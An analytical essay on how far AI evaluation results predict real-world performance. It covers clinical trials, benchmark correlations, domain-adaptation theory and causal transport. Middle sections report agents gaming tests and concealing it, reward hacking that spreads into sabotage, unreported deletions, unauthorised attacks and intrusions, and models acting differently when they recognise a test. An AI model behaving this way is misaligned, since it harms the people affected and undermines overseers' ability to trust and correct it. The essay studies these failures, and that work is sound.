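Language models can help a great deal with written cases. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those using a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. It is harder to tell whether such gains reach patients.

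Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, built AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' electronic notes and warn them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. When staff phoned patients later, 3.8 per cent of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

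*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that measured patient outcomes at the same company's clinics. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Experts again gave higher ratings to the notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group.

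After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23 per cent. The plausible range ran from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. The researchers also found no sign that the tool had harmed patients. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better. Penda designed AI Consult so that engineers can swap in another model, so repeating the trial would be fairly easy.

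A study in Nigeria helps explain why better notes may not mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) followed 660 patient visits at two clinics in early 2025. A health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A doctor then examined the patient independently and treated them, so nobody was treated based on the model's advice. Later the doctor compared the two versions of the health worker's plan, usually without knowing which was which.

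The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and liked the feedback. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. Someone who reads only the notes can judge whether a plan fits the notes, but can't tell whether the health worker missed a symptom. Giving the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded improved its advice, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's.

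The health workers did not make up for the model's weaknesses either. They followed about a third of its recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. Giving a person the final decision is a weak safeguard if that person can't tell good advice from bad.

Google tried a more modest task, helping patients prepare for an appointment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) analysed 866 conversations with 802 American adults between November 2025 and May 2026. Everyone used Gemini 2.5 Flash, some as a plain chatbot and others with instructions for it to ask about their health, explain what to expect and draw up questions for the doctor. Among those who answered a survey, 74 per cent felt prepared after using the version with instructions,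 compared with 57 per cent after using the plain one.

Both groups used the same model, so the difference came from the instructions, and no exam score for Gemini 2.5 Flash could have predicted it. Doctors who reviewed the conversations also rated the structured version as more thorough, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' ratings. The study had no group that prepared without AI, so it can't show whether either chatbot prepared patients better than writing their own list of questions would have.

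## How far does a result on one kind of task predict another in today's models?

Exam scores were a weak guide to how language models would do in courts and clinics, but exams differ from that work in almost every way. Researchers can run a narrower test by giving many models the same set of benchmarks and checking whether the models that do well on one also do well on the rest. Scores on tests of skill do rise together, though less reliably among the best models, which are the ones people usually choose between. There is less evidence about behaviour, such as whether a model cheats or goes beyond its instructions, and that evidence is more worrying.

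### The general factor

To look for a general factor, researchers draw up a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates. If nearly all the correlations are positive, one number per model, a weighted average of its scores, can stand in for much of the table. Psychologists have done the same with human test scores for over a century. The share of variance is the proportion of the differences between models that this number captures. In the simplest case, where k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the share is

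(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Four benchmarks that all correlate at 0.8 therefore give a share of 85 per cent.

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, found that a single general factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in scores on two leaderboards, one with 1,232 models and the other with 88. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, but the correlation with size was only 0.49. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted the data better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

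In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this kind of summary to predict how well GPT-4 and other models would do as agents, which use tools to act over many steps. The predictions were accurate even though they were based on benchmarks on which a model only answers questions, which is good evidence of transfer from one kind of task to another.

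But a correlation also depends on which models are in the table. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and something specific to the benchmark. If general ability has variance V among the models compared, and the specific part has variance S, two benchmarks correlate at

V / (V + S).

On a leaderboard that runs from tiny models to very large ones, V might be nine times S, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Among the best few models, whose general ability is similar, V may be no larger than S, and the correlation drops to 0.5 or lower although no model or benchmark has changed. A company choosing between two leading models can't assume that a correlation from the whole leaderboard applies to its choice.

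### How well agent benchmarks predict one another

Researchers often check whether two benchmarks rank the same models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Exgentic (Bandel and colleagues, 2026) found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 among six very different agent benchmarks. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, here about 10 to 72 per cent.

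*AgentVQA* (2026) adds comparisons for a benchmark of the visual skills agents need. Patel and colleagues describe a competition in which 149 teams built agents to maintain industrial equipment. The organisers ranked the teams on public tasks and then on hidden ones.

| Rankings compared | Rank correlation | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six agent benchmarks with one another | 0.32 to 0.85 | Exgentic |
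| Agents' visual skills and general visual reasoning | 0.67 | *AgentVQA* |
| Agents' visual skills and hard science questions | 0.59 | *AgentVQA* |
| Agents' visual skills and reading charts | 0.44 | *AgentVQA* |
| Questions on spatial planning and interactive physical tasks | 0.90 | *AgentVQA* |
| Public and hidden planning tasks | 0.69 | Patel and colleagues |
| Public and hidden execution tasks | −0.13 | Patel and colleagues |

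The 0.90 figure is the most useful one here, though it covers only 12 models. The models ranked in almost the same order on a fixed set of questions about planning movements as they did in a simulated world where they had to act. So changing the format did little to weaken the prediction when the underlying skill stayed the same, whereas chart reading was a poor predictor even though both benchmarks used images.

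The correlation of −0.13 is weak evidence because it comes from only 13 teams, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.64 and 0.45. The planning result is firmer. Teams that did well on the public tasks also tended to do well on the hidden ones, but average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks.

*APTBench* (2025) reports that scores on general knowledge, coding and mathematics correlated weakly, and mostly negatively, with scores on agent benchmarks. This seems to contradict Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. A narrow range of models could explain at least part of the discrepancy, because when models have similar general ability, differences in their specific strengths matter more. The negative correlations don't show that knowing more makes a model a worse agent.

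Rankings are also easier to predict than scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested whether a small selection of tasks could predict results on eight agent benchmarks. Predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 however the researchers split the data. Score predictions were less stable, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation at best but only 65 per cent when the scaffold (the prompts, tools and other software around the model) changed. Predicted rankings are enough for someone who only needs to pick the best model, but a hospital or a bank also needs the score to judge whether that model is good enough.

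A score can also misrepresent the skill it is supposed to measure. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe scores that were too high and scores that were too low. Some agents scored too high because they found the answers online or altered the code that graded them. Others scored too low because a tool was missing or the grader was too strict. The researchers also cite a finding that maintainers of software projects would reject half of the code fixes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Those fixes work, but maintainers also care whether other people can read the code and build on it.

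### Differences between kinds of work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's skill by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that the best models' horizons differed more than a hundredfold across nine benchmarks. They were an hour or more on many coding and reasoning benchmarks, but about two minutes for operating a computer through its screen, possibly because the models had poor tools for that.

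Those lengths are well out of date and hard to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's main set of software tasks and found that errors in the human completion times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that size would still be far too small to explain a hundredfold gap.

In 2025, AI models' results in competition mathematics were also a very poor guide to how well AI agents would do paid freelance work. Models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three months later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, video games and animation. The best agent produced work that a client would reasonably accept on 2.5 per cent of them. Agents have improved enormously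 since, so that figure is no guide to what they can do now.

### Uneven skill in late 2026

Models are far stronger now but still uneven. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled a famous question about the fastest way to multiply matrices. AI also produces good research outside mathematics. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems and a fixed coding agent run them. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem.

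Such a model may still be poor at judging research plans. TASTE, a different benchmark with a similar name, tests this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experts preferred. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton reported that the best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. In November Sarah Wang tested three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

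With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so the November results don't establish that the newer models are worse than the older one, or that Astra's judgment is worse than chance. But they are a strong reason not to assume that a model that is good at running experiments is also good at choosing between proposals.

METR (2026) saw a milder version of this in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model solved some software tasks that METR had not seen any public model solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise, and it sometimes misread subtle instructions on difficult tasks.

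One explanation is that models are best at tasks where a program can check the answer. Developers can train a model on millions of these problems, rewarding it whenever a proof checker or a set of software tests accepts its answer. They can't check a safety proposal this way. IBM's Watson had a similar advantage on Jeopardy!, where its answers could be checked against known ones, but not in cancer care.

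Checkability probably explains a good part of the pattern, but there are at least two complications. Tasks that are hard to check are also hard to grade, so disagreement among experts may lower a model's score, as it did MYCIN's. And even when a task is completely checkable, the result can depend on how the tester runs it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from unfamiliar interactive environments, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both figures from the test's organisers in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and elsewhere gives 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. Astra's score is therefore either perfect or below its main rival's, depending on the software around it, and a customer who builds different software may get neither result.

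### From chat to agents

Much of the training that makes models behave well consists of conversations. Agents also edit files, run programs and send messages, and their errors can do more harm. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested whether good conduct in conversations carries over to agent tasks.

Researchers deliberately produced a badly behaved model by giving it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then training it on real Anthropic coding exercises where cheating worked. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself. After ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts, the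 model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks.

This is a clear failure of transfer, and an evaluator who tested only conversations would have missed it. The researchers set out to create the problem, so the result does not show that released models have the same hidden problem. They also found remedies, including safety training on a wider variety of situations.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. They trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security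 class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

Training a model on a narrow kind of dishonesty can change its answers on almost any subject, while training it on most skills would be expected to have narrower effects. Training on French verbs, for example, should not change its answers about chemistry much. A developer who adds one specialised dataset to a well-behaved model therefore can't assume that earlier safety results still hold.

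Cheating can also spread without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. Agents were also given a new problem, with no record of teammates' work to copy from. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. A cheating rate measured on single agents is therefore a poor predictor of cheating among agents that share their work.

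### Cheating rates

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published the broadest comparison of cheating by AI agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

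Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, gives the figures for the Anthropic models and the two worst performers.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
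| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model. Google's three models range from 8 to nearly 63 per cent, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about others from the same company.

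Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it can hide a problem concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent. That rate would be low for most customers, but a customer whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating constantly.

The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states an inference that many readers will draw. The experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues give it some support, since cheating on code did lead to worse behavior. The reverse inference, that a model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks will behave well when much is at stake, is weaker, because a higher-stakes task may offer opportunities to misbehave that the 25 scenarios don't contain.

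In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave five of them cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that this model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The safeguards that normally block such activity were switched off so that the testers could see what the model would attempt.

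GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the best score in Gray Swan's test, is newer than GPT-6 Astra. It may behave much better everywhere, or mainly on the kind of task Gray Swan uses. Running both tests on the same version would help show which is true.

Safety benchmarks generally agree poorly with one another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared how three of them ranked the same 18 models, and the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. One reason is that they measure different things. AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses harmful jobs. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe conduct in records of other agents' work, and a model that can do this may still carry out harmful jobs itself.

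On R-Judge, overall accuracy also rose with general knowledge (a correlation of 0.71), but the ability to leave harmless records unflagged showed little correlation with it (0.16). So a better "safety" score may partly reflect greater general knowledge. The study covered only 18 models, too few to establish whether a general factor of safety exists. Among the first seven models, a correlation of −0.64 between two of the benchmarks suggested a trade-off, but it disappeared when the researchers added the other eleven.

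### Recognising a test

Language models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can affect how they behave, and developers can partly measure this. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read some of what a model represents internally, to examine transcripts from its behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge found that in 43 per cent of them the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models.

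cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic reports how often this happened but almost nothing about whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is a good one. Suppose an audit found bad conduct in 1 per cent of transcripts. If recognising the test never changed good conduct into bad or the reverse, 1 per cent is a fair estimate for the same situations in real use. If it prevented bad conduct in every one of those 43 per cent, the true figure would be 44. Nobody thinks the extreme case is likely, but the published number alone can't rule it out.

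The effect can also go the other way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real organisations' systems. Claude may have done more harm because it took the situation for an exercise. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

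A wrong belief about the setting can't be the whole explanation. In a separate AISI evaluation, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to weak operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

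Newer models did better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had become better at noticing an evaluation. Better training would be expected to help in real use, but better recognition of tests might help only in tests.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

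The same problem is central to a dispute about how much Anthropic's evidence can support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is unlikely. Anthropic considers severe hidden misalignment very unlikely because of its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones and its tests of their behaviour. It also expects monitoring and other safeguards to limit the damage if that judgement is wrong. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

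In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

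METR and Anthropic largely agreed on the conclusion but disagreed about the reasons for it, and those reasons affect whether the conclusion holds for later models. If training has made Claude trustworthy, a successor trained in a similar way may be trustworthy too. But if Claude is safe mainly because it can't yet do enough damage, the argument will stop holding as its skills improve.

METR's review has limits. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research and development.

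In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. If it did, a rising score would be evidence of little beyond performance on the benchmark itself.

An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities depends on tests of skill, which have also become harder to interpret. In June, METR gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5, one of the main models in Anthropic's August report, and they were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic.

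## Can theory say when a result will carry over?

When tests are insufficient, as METR's were for Mythos 5, evaluators have to rely partly on judgment. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to work out what that judgment must include. They can often state exactly what must be true for a result to carry over, but someone usually still has to check whether it is true in the target domain.

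### When only the mix of cases changes

Suppose a system gets 98 per cent of easy cases right and 68 per cent of hard ones. In the source domain, 10 per cent of cases are hard, so its score is

0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95 per cent.

In the target domain, 60 per cent are hard, and the score becomes

0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 68 = 80 per cent.

The system is no worse at either kind of case, but it now gets one case in five wrong instead of one in twenty. Anyone who knew its accuracy on each kind of case and the new mix of cases could have predicted this error rate before deployment, using a method statisticians call reweighting.

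The overall score alone isn't enough to make this prediction. A different system that was right on 95 per cent of the cases in each group would also score 95 per cent in the source domain, but its score would stay the same in the target. The prediction also depends heavily on cases that were rare in the original test. If that test had 1,000 cases, only 100 were hard, and the 68 per cent accuracy measured on them could easily be nine points too high or too low. An error of that size would change the source score by less than one point, but the target prediction by more than five.

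Reweighting works only if accuracy within each group stays the same. If the target's hard cases are harder than the source's, and the system gets only half of them right, its score falls to 69 per cent. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) states this condition formally, as the usual guarantees' assumption that inputs relate to right answers in the same way in both domains. Somebody also has to choose the right groups. Sorting Project Maven's pictures by weather would not have predicted its poor results in the Philippines, where the background changed from dust to jungle.

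### A ceiling on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a guarantee that does not require anyone to sort cases into groups. It applies to systems that answer yes or no, such as spam filters:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

Here h is the rule the system has learned, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target cases it gets wrong.

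The second term, ½d, measures the distance between the domains. Any two rules that the learning method could have produced disagree on some fraction of source cases and some fraction of target cases. The term is the largest difference between those two fractions across all such pairs of rules.

λ is the source error plus the target error of the single rule for which that sum is lowest.

The proof compares the system with the best joint rule, h*. The system can be wrong on a target case only if h* is also wrong or the two disagree. They disagree in the target at most ½d more often than in the source. In the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding h*'s target error, ½d and the two source errors gives the bound.

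If the source error is 5 per cent, ½d is 10 percentage points and λ is 2 points, the target error is at most 17 per cent. It may be much lower, because the bound has to cover the worst case.

Developers can estimate the distance between the two domains without knowing any right answers in the target domain. Roughly, they train a second program to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does little better than guessing, the domains are close. The full theorem adds a margin for the limited number of samples.

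They can't estimate λ this way, because it includes an error rate on target cases, and counting errors requires the right answers. A developer with enough of those answers could skip the bound and measure the system's target error directly. So in practice, developers assume that λ is small. That assumption is reasonable for spam, because people mostly agree about which messages are spam.

It can also be badly wrong, as with the bare trees that are healthy in January and dying in July. If photographs from the two months look identical, the distance is zero, but any rule that uses only the photograph will have error rates in the two months that add up to 100 per cent, so λ is 100 per cent and the bound is useless. Epic's sepsis model had a milder form of this problem because Epic and the Michigan researchers dated the start of sepsis differently.

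Some engineers try to reduce the distance between two domains by training a system to represent both in the same way. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that this can backfire. With one well-known method, the lowest combined error that a single rule could achieve on both domains was much higher than with an ordinary network that had not been adapted. Making the domains look alike can remove details that a good rule needs.

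### Predicting the effect of using a system

A hospital also needs to know what difference a system would make, which its accuracy can't show. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can take an effect measured in one population and calculate it for another. Their basic transport formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z),

where the sum runs over all values of z. P describes the source population, where somebody has run an experiment, and P\* describes the target, where nobody has. The outcome is y, and do(x) means that the experimenters imposed the treatment x instead of letting people choose it. z is a characteristic such as age. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers have measured a treatment's effect on each age group in Los Angeles and want to predict its overall effect in New York, where people are older. They weight each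 group's result by that group's share of New York's population.

Suppose a city hospital runs a trial of a program that warns doctors about possible mistakes, and a rural hospital wants to know whether to buy it.

| Patients | Treated correctly with the program | Treated correctly without it | Share in the city | Share in the country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 95% | 93% | 80% | 50% |
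| Complex | 80% | 60% | 20% | 50% |

In the city hospital, doctors treat 92 per cent of patients correctly with the program and 86.4 per cent without it, a gain of 5.6 points. The formula predicts that doctors in the rural hospital would treat 87.5 per cent correctly with the program and 76.5 per cent without it, a gain of 11 points. The rural hospital should expect more mistakes than the city hospital but almost twice the benefit. A manager who looked only at the lower accuracy might reject the program for the hospital it would help more.

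To use the formula, the rural hospital needs to know what share of its patients are complex, which it can find by counting them. It also has to assume that the program would help each kind of patient as much as it did in the city. That assumption fails if rural doctors ignore the warnings or have no specialist to call when a warning appears.

The choice of z matters too. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers recorded people's language skill instead of their age, and language skill has no effect of its own on the treatment. New Yorkers turn out to have different skills. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if that is only because New Yorkers learn the language younger and the two cities have the same mix of ages, but not if New Yorkers are older. Data that leave out age look the same in both situations, so collecting more of them can't show which calculation is right.

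The formula also fails when the treatment changes z. For example, a drug may lower cholesterol, which may in turn affect heart disease. Researchers would then have to weight the results by how cholesterol responds to the drug in the target population, and even that works only under further assumptions about what causes what.

In Pearl and Bareinboim's method, researchers draw a diagram of the causes and mark every place where the two populations might differ. They then apply a set of rules to determine whether they can calculate the target effect from the data they have, and with which formula. If they have to mark every variable, they can learn nothing about the target from the experiment.

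This answers the question of when a result carries over, but it starts from the diagram, which has to come from knowledge of the subject. For an AI system, the diagram would have to include whatever causes the system's errors, and developers often don't know that. Drawing it still forces people to state the premise they usually leave out. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

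### Models that tie on the source test

Even if one model transfers well, a retrained copy with the same test score may not. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the source test. These models may behave very differently in another domain, and the source test doesn't determine which one the developer gets.

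Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers. β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is how many days that person stays infectious. At first, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. A forecaster can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not the two numbers separately. The rate is 0.1 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.15 and D is 20. But in the model, about 6 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30 per cent at the peak of the second. More early case counts wouldn't help a forecaster choose between them, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

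The same thing happens with trained networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the arbitrary choices made during training. On the standard test, the models averaged 75.9 per cent, and their scores typically varied by about a tenth of a point. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7 per cent and varied more than 20 times as much. A model's standard score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated pictures.

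Most of the fall from 76 to 20 per cent was common to all 50 models, so it was ordinary distribution shift. Underspecification explains the differences between the models.

Those differences also show how large Ben-David's distance can be. D'Amour and colleagues used a second test of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Pairs of models disagreed on about 25 per cent of the standard pictures of those kinds of objects, but on 51 per cent of the unusual ones. The argument behind the bound also works when there are more than two possible answers, so ½d must be at least the difference, 26 points. Many of the models may do much better than such a loose bound implies, but we can't tell which ones from the source test.

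Medical models had similar problems. Ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy varied more on photographs taken with an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The team also built 1,000 formulas that predicted eye pressure from nearly interchangeable sets of genetic markers. They did about equally well on British patients, but their ranking there had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on patients from other backgrounds.

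These models date from 2020, and more training data helped even then. An image model trained on a far larger collection averaged 55.5 per cent on the pixelated pictures, although its copies still varied more on them than on the standard test. Today's developers have even more data, but they also release new versions often, and an equal benchmark score is weak evidence that a new version will behave like the old one in the field.

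### Support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright studies the same problem in social policy, where researchers often have excellent trials and still predict badly. In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012), she separates the claim "It works somewhere", which good trials can establish, from the claim "It will work for us". Her example is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which fed children and taught mothers how to nourish them. World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programs with at least half of the fall in malnutrition there. The Bank then paid for a similar project in Bangladesh. After six years, carers in the project areas knew more about nutrition, but malnutrition was as common there as elsewhere.

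Cartwright explains such failures by support factors, the other things that must be in place for a cause to work. In a simple case, a trial measures

average effect = average of b × (x − x′),

where x and x′ are the amounts of treatment that the two groups receive, and b represents the support factors in each person's situation. A perfect trial gives the average of b for the people who took part. Elsewhere the average will be the same only if the support factors occur in the same combinations, or by luck.

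In *Will Your Policy Work?*, Cartwright compares support factors to the ingredients of a pancake, where leaving out one of four does not produce three-quarters of a pancake. Smaller classes improved learning in a trial in Tennessee, which had enough good teachers and classrooms. When California cut class sizes across the state within months in 1996, it needed 18,400 more teachers. Schools hired many poorly qualified teachers and took over rooms used for other useful activities, and results generally did not improve.

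Cartwright argues that California needed a model of its own situation more than it needed another trial. A small local pilot could have been misleading, because a few schools can easily find good teachers. The shortage appeared when the whole state was hiring at once. AI pilots have the same weakness if they rely on a handful of expert supervisors, since a national service would need far more of them.

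Google's eye-screening system in Thailand needed well-lit photographs and a fast internet connection as much as it needed accurate software. These support factors are obvious after a visit to a clinic, but there is no general way to know that a list of support factors is complete. A list also helps only when someone has checked whether the target setting has the factors on it.

### The extrapolator's circle

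Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, treats that need to check the target as the central difficulty. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* quotes the problem from Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. People extrapolate from one population to another because they can't study the target fully. To justify this, they need to know that the same causes operate in both, but if they already know how the causes operate in the target, they don't need to extrapolate. λ raises the same difficulty in mathematical form.

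Steel replies that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. Aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould, cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Feeding them to people to see which animal humans resemble would be unethical, so researchers compared the steps by which each species processes the poison. Mice were extremely good at making it harmless at a late stage, while rats and humans were not, so the rat was the better guide. The researchers had to compare only the stages where an important difference was likely, especially late stages that any effect must pass through.

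Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, accepts the method but thinks it will rarely help people who are planning something new. Humans had already been exposed to aflatoxins, and some had developed liver cancer, so there was evidence to examine, but a new policy has not yet produced any. Khosrowi's example is giving out free bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets work if people hang them over beds, but in some places people use them for fishing. Before anyone hands out nets, planners can't tell from the target's statistics which will happen.

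Deploying an AI system for the first time usually requires a prediction of this harder kind. To help with such predictions, Khosrowi suggests testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a net. Their answers may be wrong or strategic, but can still reveal a difference that would make the plan fail. Similarly, a hospital can run a program on its old records and ask nurses what they would do with a warning at three in the morning.

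Repeated success can also support a prediction, even when nobody knows all the mechanisms. Cartwright (2011) points out that one good experiment on an electron's charge is enough for all electrons, but that causes in medicine and policy are seldom so uniform. Generalising from a series of successes requires many varied cases, a reason to think the pattern will continue, and an account of how far it extends. Waymo's record in five cities partly meets these requirements for city streets in warm places, but its freeway closures fall outside that range.

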